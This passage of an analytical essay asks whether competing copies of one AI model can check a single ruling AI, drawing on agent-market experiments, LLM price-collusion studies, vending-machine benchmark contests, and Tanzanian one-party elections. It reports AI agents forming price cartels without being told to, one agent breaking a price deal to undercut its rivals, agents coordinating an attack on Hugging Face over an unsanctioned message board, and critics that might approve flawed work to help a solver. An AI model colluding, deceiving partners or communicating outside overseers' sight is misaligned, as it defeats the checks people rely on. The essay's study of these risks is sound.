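A judge similar to the debaters isn't always worse than a different one. In the experiment on easier problems, a judge using the same model as the debaters resisted the harsh criticisms better than a weaker model from another company did. But it was also much better at mathematics, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of similarity from that of ability. A test of shared blind spots would have to compare equally capable judges that make different mistakes, and none of these debate experiments did that.

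### An economy of copies

Copies can also compete for money. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a market in which agents bid for the right to take the next step in a task. Within a task, all the agents use the same frozen language model but have different instructions, and some also have different tools or roles. Hayek's account of how prices let people use scattered knowledge inspired the design, though the agents do the kind of trading that Mises dismissed as playing at markets.

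Each agent has a fixed bid, some wealth and a condition that determines when it can take part. At each step, the highest bidder whose condition applies pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, then acts. The first agent in a task pays the system. The agent that finishes the task receives the reward for success.

Suppose three agents work on a calculation that earns 10 coins if the answer is right. A planner bids 2 coins, a calculator 5 and a checker 7. The planner pays 2 and receives 5 from the calculator, the calculator pays 5 and receives 7 from the checker, and the checker pays 7. If the answer is right, the checker receives the 10 coins and all three make a profit. If it is wrong, the first two keep their profit and the checker loses 7. The answer therefore has to be right more than 70 per cent of the time for the checker to make money on average.

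A checker that bids on hopeless calculations will go bankrupt, while one that bids only when the work looks sound can survive. A calculator that does bad work will then have trouble selling it, so a reward at the end of the task gradually affects the agents that act earlier.

Every agent also pays rent periodically, so one that never acts eventually goes bankrupt. The system removes bankrupt agents and adds new ones, either by varying the instructions of the richest agent or by correcting those of an agent that failed. A new agent bids slightly more than the rivals it first meets, so it gets at least one chance to act, even if its method looks poor.

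Bankruptcy removes some of the overbidding that worried Mises. Qi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, agents that bid more than their actions are worth eventually disappear, and the surviving bids approach the value of acting. The conditions include stable rewards and a steady chance that a nearly ideal agent will enter the market. The second condition is hard to meet because all the new agents come from the same model, which may never produce one with the method required for the task.

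### Results on five tasks

In most of the tasks, each agent had a handicap, such as a strict limit on the length of its answers or access to only one tool. The researchers compared the economy to a single agent without a handicap and to other ways of organising or improving agents.

| Task | Economy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B (% correct) | 57.0 | Unrestricted agent: 51.9 |
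| Mathematics, Gemma-2-9B (% correct) | 45.1 | Unrestricted agent: 44.3 |
| Financial research (% correct) | 60.0 | Unrestricted agent: 45.0; multi-agent debate: 50.0 |
| Scientific research (average % correct) | 8.5 | Agents that evolve by sharing experience: 1.8 |
| Running a neural network on a chip (energy multiplied by time, lower is better) | 39.3 | Unrestricted agent: 43.1; specialised method: 80.2 |
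| Sending data between computers (average cost, lower is better) | 673 | Evolutionary coding program: 930 |

The agents clearly improved with training. At the start, the Llama agents answered only 15.9 per cent of the mathematics questions correctly. The 57.0 per cent in the table matches the economy's best run, but its average was 43.9 per cent, well below the unrestricted agent's 51.9 per cent. In mathematics, the economy recovered most of the accuracy lost to the handicap but did not reliably beat a single copy free to do the whole job.

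The researchers also removed parts of the economy to see which ones mattered. In financial research, the averages were:

| Version of the economy | Average % correct |
|---|---|
| Complete | 52.5 |
| No auction | 48.0 |
| No varied copies of successful agents | 33.5 |
| No corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0 |

Removing the auction lowered performance by only 4.5 points, while removing corrections lowered it by 26.5. Much of the benefit in this task therefore came from learning from failure, which a singleton could do without a market. In mathematics, changing the size of the rent or the reward lowered the average by 2 to 5 points, so the designer's settings also had some effect.

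When the researchers added an agent with access to all the financial tools, it briefly multiplied but then fell back to a single copy, while specialists with one tool kept spreading. Competition among copies of one model can therefore sustain some variety, at least in the instructions they follow.

In the chip task, agents in a market worked against a fixed test and earned money by setting new records for low energy use and short running time. The best solutions came to use the same arrangement of calculations on the chip, which engineers already knew worked well for such problems. Nobody had given the agents that arrangement as a template, and the specialised method had not found it.

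*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) gives copies more reason to trade. In one of its markets, four publishers use the same frozen model but hold separate collections of documents, such as encyclopedia articles and medical journals. They therefore have different information, as the city's copies did when one had read the rainfall records and the other the levee reports. A sales agent combines what the publishers provide into an answer. The market learned to send questions to suitable publishers and succeeded about 73 per cent of the time in its last 100 rounds.

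### Who sets the reward

In *Economy of Minds*, the agents' payments to each other depend on a reward from outside the market. The researchers choose the tasks, decide what counts as success, and set the rent and the rules for adding and removing agents. An agent can work on the task and get richer or poorer, but its bids can't change what is rewarded.

Suppose the city paid such an economy to design the cheapest levees that would survive the highest flood in its records. An agent might realise that the records are too short. If it proposed a higher and more expensive levee, it would lose money, and the system would eventually remove it, while agents that ignored the problem would prosper. The competition would be real and might produce an excellent design for the floods on record, but that design could fail in a higher one.

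A designer could add a separate reward for showing that the main reward was mistaken. An evaluator would then have to decide which complaints were right, and the agents would compete to persuade the evaluator, which would bring back the problems of debate.

The market can also fail without anyone questioning its purpose. Qi and colleagues point out that payments between colluding agents cancel out, so bankruptcy may not remove them one by one. The group can survive if it earns enough from outside the group to cover its costs, and it could become a monopoly.

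## Observations of copies that cooperate when set to compete

Copies could also collude in contests other than that market, for any of three reasons. They may share a final goal, so they care little which of them wins. They may reason alike, so each expects the other to do whatever it does. Or collusion may be profitable, as it is for rival firms with nothing else in common. A singleton would need to know which reason applied, because giving its copies different final goals would not stop them from colluding for profit.

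### One game with different players

Suppose two copies each run a shop that sells drinking water. Each has to choose a high or a low price for the day without knowing what the other will choose. A shop's profit in coins depends on both prices:

| This shop's price | Other shop's price is high | Other shop's price is low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 0 |
| Low | 5 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A copy that cares only about its own profit does better with a low price whatever the other does. It earns 5 coins instead of 3 if the other copy's price is high, and 1 instead of 0 if it is low. The low price therefore strictly dominates the high one (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*). Two such copies both choose low and earn 1 coin each, although they could have earned 3 each by choosing high.

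Now suppose both copies want nobody in the city to drown, as an end in itself. The customers are rich visitors, and both shops' profits go into the levee fund. Each copy then considers only the total profit, which is 6 coins if both prices are high, 5 if one is, and 2 if neither is. A high price adds 1 coin to the fund if the other shop's price is high and 3 if it is low, so both copies choose a high price without needing to trust each other or make an agreement.

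The result changes again if the customers are poor families and the copies want them to keep as much of their money as possible. The copies then want the total to be small, so each chooses a low price whatever the other does. A shared final goal therefore leads to collusion only when collusion serves that goal. If the copies instead treated profit as an assigned goal, as Ana and Ben treat winning at chess, they would play like the selfish copies, whoever their customers were.

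### Hofstadter's twenty friends

Selfish copies might still cooperate if each believed that the other reasoned exactly as it did. In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter describes asking twenty friends to play this game in 1983, with dollars instead of coins. Each friend sent in one choice, which applied to their games with all nineteen others. Each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. They could not consult each other, and he told them to get as much money as possible for themselves.

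Hofstadter thought the players should all cooperate. If reasoning alone settles the answer, he argued, then everyone who reasons correctly will reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. So rational players will either all cooperate and get $57 each, or all defect and get $19 each, and they should prefer the $57. He called people superrational if they reason this way and count on the others to do the same.

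Fourteen of Douglas Hofstadter's friends defected in his prisoner's dilemma and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. One of the six had tossed a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to report that he had defected.

Sidney Nagel, who defected after a sleepless night, objected that his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's, so he might as well treat the other choices as fixed, and then defecting earns more. Hofstadter replied that his own argument doesn't need one choice to affect another. A child who notices a mistake and changes her answer from 49 to 39 doesn't alter the other children's answers, but she has reason to change her mind about what they wrote.

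The two sides use different probabilities. Suppose a selfish copy thinks that the other shop will choose the same price as it does with probability p, whichever price that is. It expects to earn 3p from a high price and p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p from a low one. The high price is better if p is more than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Nagel would instead use a fixed probability q that the other shop's price is high. On his calculation, a high price earns 3q and a low one earns 5q + (1 − q), so the low price is always better, by 1 + q.

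Hofstadter's premise fits copies better than it fitted his friends, since copies may actually reason alike. But Nagel could accept that a copy of him would certainly make the same choice and still say he should consider only what his own choice causes.

Copies may be able to avoid the dispute. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that AI agents might be able to read each other's source code, which can make cooperation an equilibrium even in a single round. Suppose each copy submits a program that chooses the high price if the other program is identical to it, and the low price otherwise. Both then earn 3 coins. If one copy secretly rewrites its program to undercut the other, the programs no longer match, so the other also chooses the low price and the cheat earns 1 coin. Even Nagel would have a reason to cooperate here, because changing his program would change what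 the other one does.

### Copies that set prices

Real firms usually meet more than once, which gives them a reason to keep prices high even if they aren't copies and never communicate. Suppose each water shop charges the high price until the other undercuts it, and the low price ever after. Undercutting earns 5 coins today and 1 in every later round, while keeping the high price earns 3 every round. If there is always an even chance of another round, both plans earn 6 coins on average. If another round is more likely, undercutting earns less.

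Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models behave like this. Two firms, both run by GPT-4, set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the recent prices of both firms and its own sales and profits, and kept notes for the next round. The researchers told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit. They did not tell it that its rival was a machine or that both firms used the same model. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

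Each unit cost 1 to supply. If both firms charged 1.47, neither could have earned more in a single round by changing only its own price, while a monopolist who owned both would have charged 1.92. When the instructions mentioned that lower prices sell more, the average price was about 1.69. When they stressed profit instead, prices were higher and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test with the profit-focused instructions using GPT-5.2, and the price averaged 1.79.

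Fear of a price war seems to be part of the explanation. The researchers went back to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, like one it might have written itself. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by 0.038. Both changes are small, about 5 per cent of the monopolist's markup, but they show that the agents' written worries about price wars affected what they charged.

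The agents had no reason to think they were facing copies of themselves, so Hofstadter's argument probably doesn't explain their high prices. They might still have settled on high prices more easily because they thought alike. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and changed one difference between sellers at a time. One difference was whether an agent was patient and aimed for long-run profit, or short-sighted and aimed for immediate profit.

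| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents using models of different sizes | 21% |
| One patient agent, one simple learning algorithm | 2–8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

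The two short-sighted agents competed, even though they were as much alike as the two patient ones. Economists would predict much the same of human firms, because a firm that cares only about today has less to fear from a price war, and collusion is harder to sustain with more rivals. So the ordinary profit motive explains much of what Keppo and colleagues found. The agents' similar reasoning may also have helped them collude, because collusion broke down when a language model faced a simple learning algorithm that could not interpret its pricing signals.

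### Markets with mixed models

If copies collude because they are copies, mixing models should lower prices. Lee (2026) tested this in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, using markets with four sellers and the cheapest versions of models from four companies. Each kind of market ran 20 times for 200 rounds, and the sellers could not communicate. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The last column below shows how much of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit the sellers captured.

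| Sellers | Average price | Share of extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT copies did badly because they charged so much that many customers stopped buying. Across all the markets, mixed groups captured 31 per cent of the extra profit and groups of copies 40 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The market with one of each model seemed less collusive than the average market of copies, but the difference is not significant after correcting for the seven mixtures tested. Lee also describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of the same model colluded about as much as pairs from different companies.

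However, the opening prices show how alike copies can be. All 220 Gemini sellers began at 3.00, and all 220 Claude sellers began at 2.50. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price then stayed at 3.00, which was far above the monopoly price and left each seller with less than half the profit it would have made by competing. In their notes, the agents described this result as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Profit can't explain why the sellers kept a price that made them all poorer, so these four markets are better evidence for the effect of similar reasoning than the profitable ones. But the GPT copies opened at widely varying prices, so using the same model does not guarantee the same choice.

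Hansen, Misra and Pai, in *Algorithmic Collusion*, show that algorithms can end up charging as much as a monopolist even when they ignore their competitors' prices and experiment only with their own, if the experiments give clear enough results. So a city that saw its copies all charging high prices could not conclude that they had decided to cooperate.

### Rivals that send each other email

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a benchmark of the same name from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety. A model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, which includes ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. In a version called the Arena, several agents run rival machines.

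Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between three different models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which could email each other under pseudonyms. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. In a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. This lowered its margin from 65 cents a bottle to 64 and gave it a chance to take customers from both of them.

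Sol's conduct fits the first version of the water shops, in which a promise to charge the high price can't be relied on. But agreements can work for a while. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes an Arena contest in which Claude Opus 4.6 coordinated prices and bottled water rose to $3.

The models in the later contest came from three companies, so agents can agree to fix prices without being copies of one another. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the models knew they were in a simulation, so they may have behaved differently from agents in a real business.

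A designer could forbid email, but would have to make sure the ban worked. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August 2026 by the research organisation METR, reports that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

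### Models told that they face themselves

No agent in the pricing experiments was told that it was facing a copy. Long and Teplica (2025) did tell agents this in *The AI in the Mirror*, using a different game. In each of 20 rounds, two players each received 10 points and decided how many to put into a common pot, which grew by 60 per cent and was split equally between them. Each point contributed therefore returned 0.8 points to each player, so the contributor lost 0.2 points but the players' total rose by 0.6.

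GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The instructions described the opponent as "another AI agent" in some games and falsely gave it the model's own name in others. The table shows how much using the model's own name changed the average contribution per round when both players had the same kind of instructions.

| Model | Told to put collective welfare first | Rules only | Told to maximise its own points |
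|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +0.1 | +2.6 |

The last column fits Hofstadter's argument that a selfish player who thinks it faces itself has a reason to give, because it can expect the other to give too. But his argument doesn't explain why players who were already trying to help the group gave less to a supposed copy. Naming the opponent in every round may have made the game seem more competitive. Sonnet 4's output sometimes included remarks about these reminders and questions about what they meant.

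The effect also depended heavily on the procedure. In a second study, Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name each round, and no longer asked the models to explain their choices. For selfish pairs, the changes ranged from −0.6 to +0.5 points. A model's belief that it is playing against itself can therefore affect cooperation, but it did not do so consistently in these models.

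The opponents in both studies were in fact different models, so the experiment separates the effect of believing one faces a copy from the effect of facing one. The agents in the pricing experiments of Fish and colleagues did face copies but were not told so. Neither design tests the effect of a shared final goal. Instructions to seek profit or collective welfare only set an assigned goal, and, as Hadfield and Koh point out, nobody can be sure what today's AI agents are really optimising.

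The two versions of the water shops with a shared goal suggest a test. The same copies could play two single-round games, one in which high prices serve something they already want and one in which high prices harm it, with the same profits and information about each other in both. Copies acting on a shared final goal should charge high prices in the first game and low prices in the second, while copies that cared only about their own profit, or chose alike out of habit, should charge the same prices in both. Researchers would first have to find out what the copies want for its own sake, which may be the hardest part.

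### Harmful collusion and useful cooperation

Suppose the city asks two copies to bid on delivering sand because it doesn't know which of their quarries is cheaper. If the copies cooperate by agreeing to bid 40 coins each, they defeat the purpose of the bidding, since the city can't tell which quarry is cheaper and may choose the more expensive one. If they instead cooperate by comparing their costs and truthfully reporting the lower one, the city learns what it wanted to know without a contest.

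High prices leave some people without goods, even when a singleton owns every shop and the profit only moves between its accounts. In the market that Lee used, about 2 per cent of demand goes unserved when all four sellers charge the competitive price, and about 24 per cent when they charge the monopoly price.

Some collusion does both harm and good. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes agents that could each sell more than one product and that divided the market between them without being told to. As Lee explains, each agent withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply. This avoids waste in production but leaves buyers with only one seller of each product. A singleton could keep the savings by assigning the products itself, though it would need another way to set prices.

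Contests meant to produce new knowledge are easier to spoil. If two copies of KataGo agreed to pass immediately in every training game, they would save nearly all the computation and learn almost nothing about Go. A critic that agrees with a solution after checking it carefully does no harm, but one that agrees in order to help the solver win leaves any mistake hidden. The city would receive the same report of "no objections" either way, so it would have to include some solutions with known flaws to find out whether the critic was still checking.

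## Institutional records: what rivals under one creed could challenge

Two copies of KataGo can beat each other, but neither can change what counts as winning at Go. In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers also set a fixed goal, so the results can't show whether rivals could replace an aim they share. Some institutions have let their members compete under a common creed for decades, and their records give some idea of what such contests can change.

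### What outsiders correct

A bad singleton would escape the outside pressures that limit the damage when a state goes bad. Bostrom mentions several of these pressures: invasion, emigration, the example of better neighbours, the risk that a ruinous economic system will leave the state behind its competitors, and inventions made elsewhere that may eventually reach it.

A singleton could imitate some of these pressures within its borders. Suppose the city splits into two districts, copies run both, and one builds levees while the other builds a reservoir. People can move to whichever district stays drier, engineers can borrow the other district's pumps, and the drier district's success may embarrass officials in the wetter one.

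Invasion and economic defeat are harder to imitate, because they don't require the losing government's consent, and no district could overthrow the singleton. The districts also differ only where the singleton lets them. If the copies in both districts think the poorest quarter isn't worth protecting, a family that moves from one to the other will find the same policy.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on singletons

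Yudkowsky has argued that the lack of challengers can be an advantage. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which he and the economist Robin Hanson argued in late 2008 about whether one AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. In one post, "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky says that he finds the future without a singleton the obviously abhorrent one. Like Bostrom, he fears that independent powers would waste resources on defence and on a race into space.

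He adds that a world can abolish slavery or child abuse only if it can stop agents from doing certain things with their own computers. Otherwise, a sadist could hold a vast population of minds captive in a remote star system and fend off every rescuer.

Bostrom's worry about bad rules that nobody can overturn is compatible with Yudkowsky's wish to protect a few good ones from ever being overturned. German voters can replace their government, for example, but no majority in parliament can remove the constitution's guarantee of human dignity. The hard part is deciding in advance which rules deserve this protection, since a mistake in one of them would be permanent.

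Yudkowsky also describes a fallback in case no AI can improve itself fast enough to take over. People who had copied their minds into computers could set up a constitutional operating system, with a majority vote controlling the root account, which can change anything. Voters could change the singleton's aims if some of them wanted different ones. A thousand copies with the same final goal would all vote the same way on that goal, so the size of the majority required would make no difference.

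In his next post, "Stuck In Throat", Hanson instead says he finds it hard to believe that an AI could go from much stupider than people to much smarter in less than a week, before anyone had time to react. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, he grants that we might want a singleton if we could choose what kind, but he is wary of the total war that creating one might require. He and Yudkowsky were arguing mainly about how a singleton might arise. Hanson did not say whether contests inside one could substitute for the correctives Bostrom lists.

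They did agree that competitors who share values mind less if another wins and are more likely to share information. Sharing information should help them predict how high a river will rise, but losers who mind less also have less reason to try to unseat the winner.

### Assumptions that a whole community shares

The philosopher Helen Longino explains in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) why a community can argue freely and still miss a mistake. Evidence supports a hypothesis only when combined with background assumptions. For example, anthropologists who assumed that hunting by men drove human evolution took ancient chipped stones for hunting tools. Others, who gave the main role to women's gathering, took similar stones for tools to dig up and prepare plants, and the stones alone could not show which interpretation was right.

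Longino argues that scientists become objective by criticising each other's assumptions. This requires public venues for criticism, a community that responds to it, shared standards, and equal intellectual authority. A singleton's copies could meet all these conditions, perhaps better than any university, because no copy would have reason to think itself cleverer than another. But Longino points out that when an entire community holds an assumption, nobody notices or criticises it until someone arrives who doesn't share it.

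Thomas Kuhn's essay "Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice" (1977) is in effect a reply, though he wrote it earlier and to answer other critics. He lists five things scientists want from a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Scientists can share all five values and still choose different theories, because the list doesn't determine how to apply or weigh each one.

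He illustrates this with Copernicus, whose astronomy put the sun at the centre. It was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, and calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system. Copernicus explained the broad pattern of the planets' movements more simply, but Ptolemy's system fitted better with the physics of the time, which needed the earth to stand still. Astronomers could therefore prefer different systems depending on whether they cared more about simplicity or consistency with physics.

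Kuhn thinks science benefits from this, because a few people work on a new theory before the rest find it convincing, instead of everyone switching at once like Kitcher's chemists.

Kuhn traces the variation partly to differences in scientists' experience and personality. Copies start out with the same experience and personality, but later experience could produce the variation he describes. A copy that has spent years repairing levees after storms might come to value speed more than one that has spent them designing dams. Over time, such disagreement can also change what a value means. Kuhn notes that numerical agreement was once a test only for astronomy and later spread to mechanics, chemistry and parts of biology. But no astronomer in his example challenges accuracy itself, so Longino's problem remains for any value that everyone holds and nobody thinks to question.

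### Two candidates from one party

Tanzania held contested elections under one party from 1965 to 1990. Tanganyika, the mainland, had become independent in 1961 under Julius Nyerere, and his party, the Tanganyika African National Union (TANU), had won almost every seat. Langa's *The Tanzanian Elections*, a sympathetic account from the time, quotes Nyerere's complaint that voters had no real choice. Only one independent had ever beaten a TANU candidate, and he was a TANU member who kept recruiting for the party during his campaign. People would accept anyone TANU put up, so in practice the party machinery chose the members of parliament.

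Nyerere responded by making TANU the only legal party and having it put up two candidates for each seat. He appointed a commission to work out the details. According to *The one-party state in Tanzania*, he told its members not to consider whether the country should have one party: "That decision has already been taken." But the commission did look for ideas abroad. The Citizen's *How Tanzania became a single-party state in 1965* reports that it sent two members each to Guinea and Yugoslavia when advisers from those countries couldn't come. A singleton couldn't seek outside advice this way because there would be no other governments to consult.

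In 1965, 803 people sought nomination and TANU endorsed 208, according to The Citizen's *How ministers lost in the first single party General Election in 1965*. Voters had two candidates in 101 constituencies and one in the other six. Langa explains that district branches chose the candidates and TANU's central executive had to ratify them, after which it was an offence for anyone else to stand. The two rivals then campaigned from the same platform with equal help from the party. Time's *Tanzania* adds that three referees supervised each contest.

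Voters removed many powerful people. Time reported that only 16 members of the old parliament won re-election and that the losers included nine ranking party officials. The count doesn't show how many of the other members lost at the polls, since some failed to win nomination and others may not have stood. The finance minister, Paul Bomani, lost by 14,146 votes to 9,636 on The Citizen's figures, though Langa gives a much narrower margin. Bibi Titi Mohamed, who led the party's women's wing, lost by 18,145 votes to 7,343.

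Many members also lost their seats in later elections. According to *Electoral Politics in Tanzania*, more than a third of the former members who stood again in 1970 were defeated. The Citizen's *1975 elections turn hard nut to crack for key ministers* (2020) gives a figure of over 75 per cent for 1975, but attributes it only to unnamed reports.

*The one-party state in Tanzania* lists ethnic differences, religious suspicions, the fragile union with Zanzibar and the one-party system itself as taboo topics for candidates in the 1965 campaign. Nyerere had complained that rival parties either argue about trivialities or bring a country close to civil war. The account suggests that his government feared civil war so much that it may have reduced its own election to trivialities. Voters could still choose a candidate for reasons that neither candidate could mention.

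The historian Emma Hunter (2015) writes that the candidates might not disagree on policy but found other ways to stand out. Each had a symbol on the ballot paper, a hoe or a house, to help people who couldn't read, and candidates used these too. Hyden and Leys (1972), in *Elections and Politics in Single-party Systems*, mention letters to a newspaper in 1971 claiming that peasants had voted for the symbols instead of the candidates.

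A politician who lost his seat could still hold power. After Bomani was defeated, Nyerere appointed him to parliament and gave him another cabinet post. Hyden and Leys, who studied Kenya as well as Tanzania, observe that the new members came from the same levels of society as the old ones.

TANU's leaders were the ones who changed its aims during these years. Hyden and Leys suggest that the leaders may have considered national unity their hardest task in 1965, but by the end of 1966 they had decided that building a socialist society was harder. In 1967 they proclaimed socialism and self-reliance as national policy in the Arusha Declaration. Voters then tended to reject members who had done little to carry out the new policy, so the elections helped enforce the creed the leaders had chosen.

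These elections could also protect the people already in charge. Van Donge and Liviga (1989) report in *The 1985 Tanzanian parliamentary elections* that 1,145 candidates competed for 119 constituencies in 1985. Several outspoken members lost, while several old-guard politicians who had been involved in scandals regained their positions. Van Donge and Liviga call the result a victory for the political establishment.

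In 1990 Nyerere, who was no longer president but still led the party, reopened the question of whether Tanzania should allow other parties. Communist governments had just fallen across Eastern Europe. More than three quarters of the people who gave their views to a presidential commission wanted to keep the one-party system, but the commission recommended ending it, and parliament legalised other parties in 1992. Contests within the party had replaced hundreds of members over 25 years without bringing about this change, which came from Tanzania's leaders with the help of events abroad.

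Tanzanian candidates are only partly comparable to copies. They kept quiet about the union with Zanzibar because the party didn't allow them to discuss it, and some may have disagreed strongly with the official view. The record is therefore better evidence about contests that an authority supervises than about contests between people who share values. Lifting a ban would be enough to reveal hidden disagreement among politicians, but copies that really shared the singleton's aims might not criticize those aims even if the singleton let them.

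### Arguing against saints

For about four centuries from 1587, a Catholic Church official called the Promoter of the Faith, nicknamed the devil's advocate, prepared the case against each candidate for sainthood. He looked for faults in the candidate's life and writings, for unreliable witnesses and for natural explanations of supposed miracles. A lawyer for the candidate then had to answer him in writing.

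Unlike the assigned dissenters in laboratory studies, who read arguments somebody else had written, he had the files, often had years to study them, and had to find the objections himself. He also shared the faith of everyone else involved. He could argue that a particular nun had been vain or that a cure had been natural, but arguing that there were no saints, or that the Pope had no right to declare them, would have been outside his job.

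Pope John Paul II's 1983 constitution *Divinus Perfectionis Magister* reorganised the procedure. It gave much of the work to an official called a relator, who supervises a historical study of the candidate that should include the unfavourable evidence. The Promoter of the Faith kept his title but now chairs a meeting of theologians and reports on it, instead of opposing the candidate in something like a trial. The Church replaced two advocates with one investigator, the reverse of what Dewatripont and Tirole recommend for people who work for a prize.

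John Paul II canonised 482 people, far more than any earlier pope. Saints may have become easier to make because nobody was arguing against them any more, but several other things changed as well. The Church reduced the usual number of miracles from four to two. Under the old rules, officials in Rome normally had to wait until fifty years after a candidate's death to debate his or her virtues, whereas a diocese could now open a case after five. Local bishops took over more of the investigation. The Pope also wanted saints from more parts of the world.

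The total also depends heavily on group canonisations. Three ceremonies, for martyrs of Korea, Vietnam and China, account for 340 of the 482. In 2013 Pope Francis canonised together more than 800 people whom Ottoman soldiers had killed at Otranto in 1480. Isolating the effect of the devil's advocate would require comparing similar candidates under both procedures, with all other rules the same, but the Church never ran the two side by side.

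Even such a comparison would count decisions without showing which were mistaken. If the new procedure approved more candidates, the old one might have rejected people who deserved to be saints. Historians can check whether a candidate owned slaves or forged a letter, but no test that believers and unbelievers both accept can show whether someone is in heaven. The Church judges its own verdict, as the singleton would judge its own aims.

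Church officials can still hear from outsiders under the reformed procedure. In 2001 officials in Washington interviewed the journalist Christopher Hitchens, an atheist who had written a hostile book about Mother Teresa. He could offer evidence about her that a believer might have overlooked or excused, which is something Longino thinks a community needs. But the officials had asked him whether Mother Teresa was a saint, so his opinion that there was no God could not affect the decision. The Church canonised her in 2016.

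### Copies that consent to deletion

Neither Tanzania nor the Church could stop its members from changing. Politicians grow disillusioned and priests lose their faith. A singleton made of software might be able to prevent such changes in its members.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers emulations, software models that reproduce the behaviour of particular human brains. An owner could save an emulation at its most alert, start a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. People who cared about their own survival would object, but some emulations might not, either because they saw another copy as a continuation of themselves or because they were as devoted to a cause as a soldier is to a country. Shulman calls a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims a superorganism.

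Copies that start with the same loyalties might change as they have different experiences. Shulman suggests that members of a superorganism could agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values diverged. Fresh copies of the same saved state would replace them.

Suppose each of a thousand copies has a 1 per cent chance per year of coming to reject the singleton's aims. If the copies are never replaced, about 96 will have rejected those aims after ten years, which may be enough to organise an opposition. If they are all replaced with fresh copies every week, there is about an 18 per cent chance that any copy will have rejected the aims by the end of a given week, and any that has will be replaced the next day.

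Replacing the copies needn't erase everything they learn. Shulman notes that an owner could save an emulation's new state after it has learned something useful. But a copy that has studied floods for a year may have learned about rivers and also come to doubt the city's priorities, possibly for the same reasons. Someone then has to decide whether to keep the new version, and if the original copy decides, it will probably treat the doubts as damage.

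Shulman imagines governments using billions of such copies to staff an ideologically uniform army, police force and bureaucracy. They could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". The method preserves whatever values the saved copy had, so its results depend on those values.

Hanson expects societies of emulations to be wary of groups of copies that favour each other, which he compares to family clans. He argues that industrial economies did better by weakening such clans, because people then moved more freely between jobs and cities and worked fairly with strangers. Clans of copies would cooperate even more closely than families, so they could cause worse nepotism and put the wrong workers in jobs. He therefore expects firms and cities to avoid relying heavily on any one clan.

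This gives some reassurance about a world with many clans, because the others can refuse to hire or trust one that grows too strong. But it doesn't help with a singleton in which every firm, court and police station belongs to the same clan, because no outsiders would be left to be wary of it.

### The dilemma of drift

A designer who wants copies to act as independent critics therefore faces a dilemma. If the copies live apart for long enough, some may come to want different things and can then sincerely challenge the singleton's aims. But those copies no longer share the designer's values, and the designer may have created a real enemy. Preventing the copies from diverging protects the designer's values, but it also preserves any mistakes in them.

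The dilemma concerns only challenges to the copies' aims, since copies can correct each other about floods without changing what they want. A designer might accept drift in beliefs but forbid it in final goals, though the two could be hard to separate. For example, a copy that learns how people in the poorest quarter live may change its beliefs, its priorities or both.

Drift is also a poor method of correction if it is random. Suppose a fault in a copy's memory makes it stop caring whether children drown. It now sincerely opposes the city's aims, but its opposition is no evidence against them. A copy that changed its mind after hearing a good argument would be more useful. To tell these cases apart, the designer would have to use values that are themselves in dispute.

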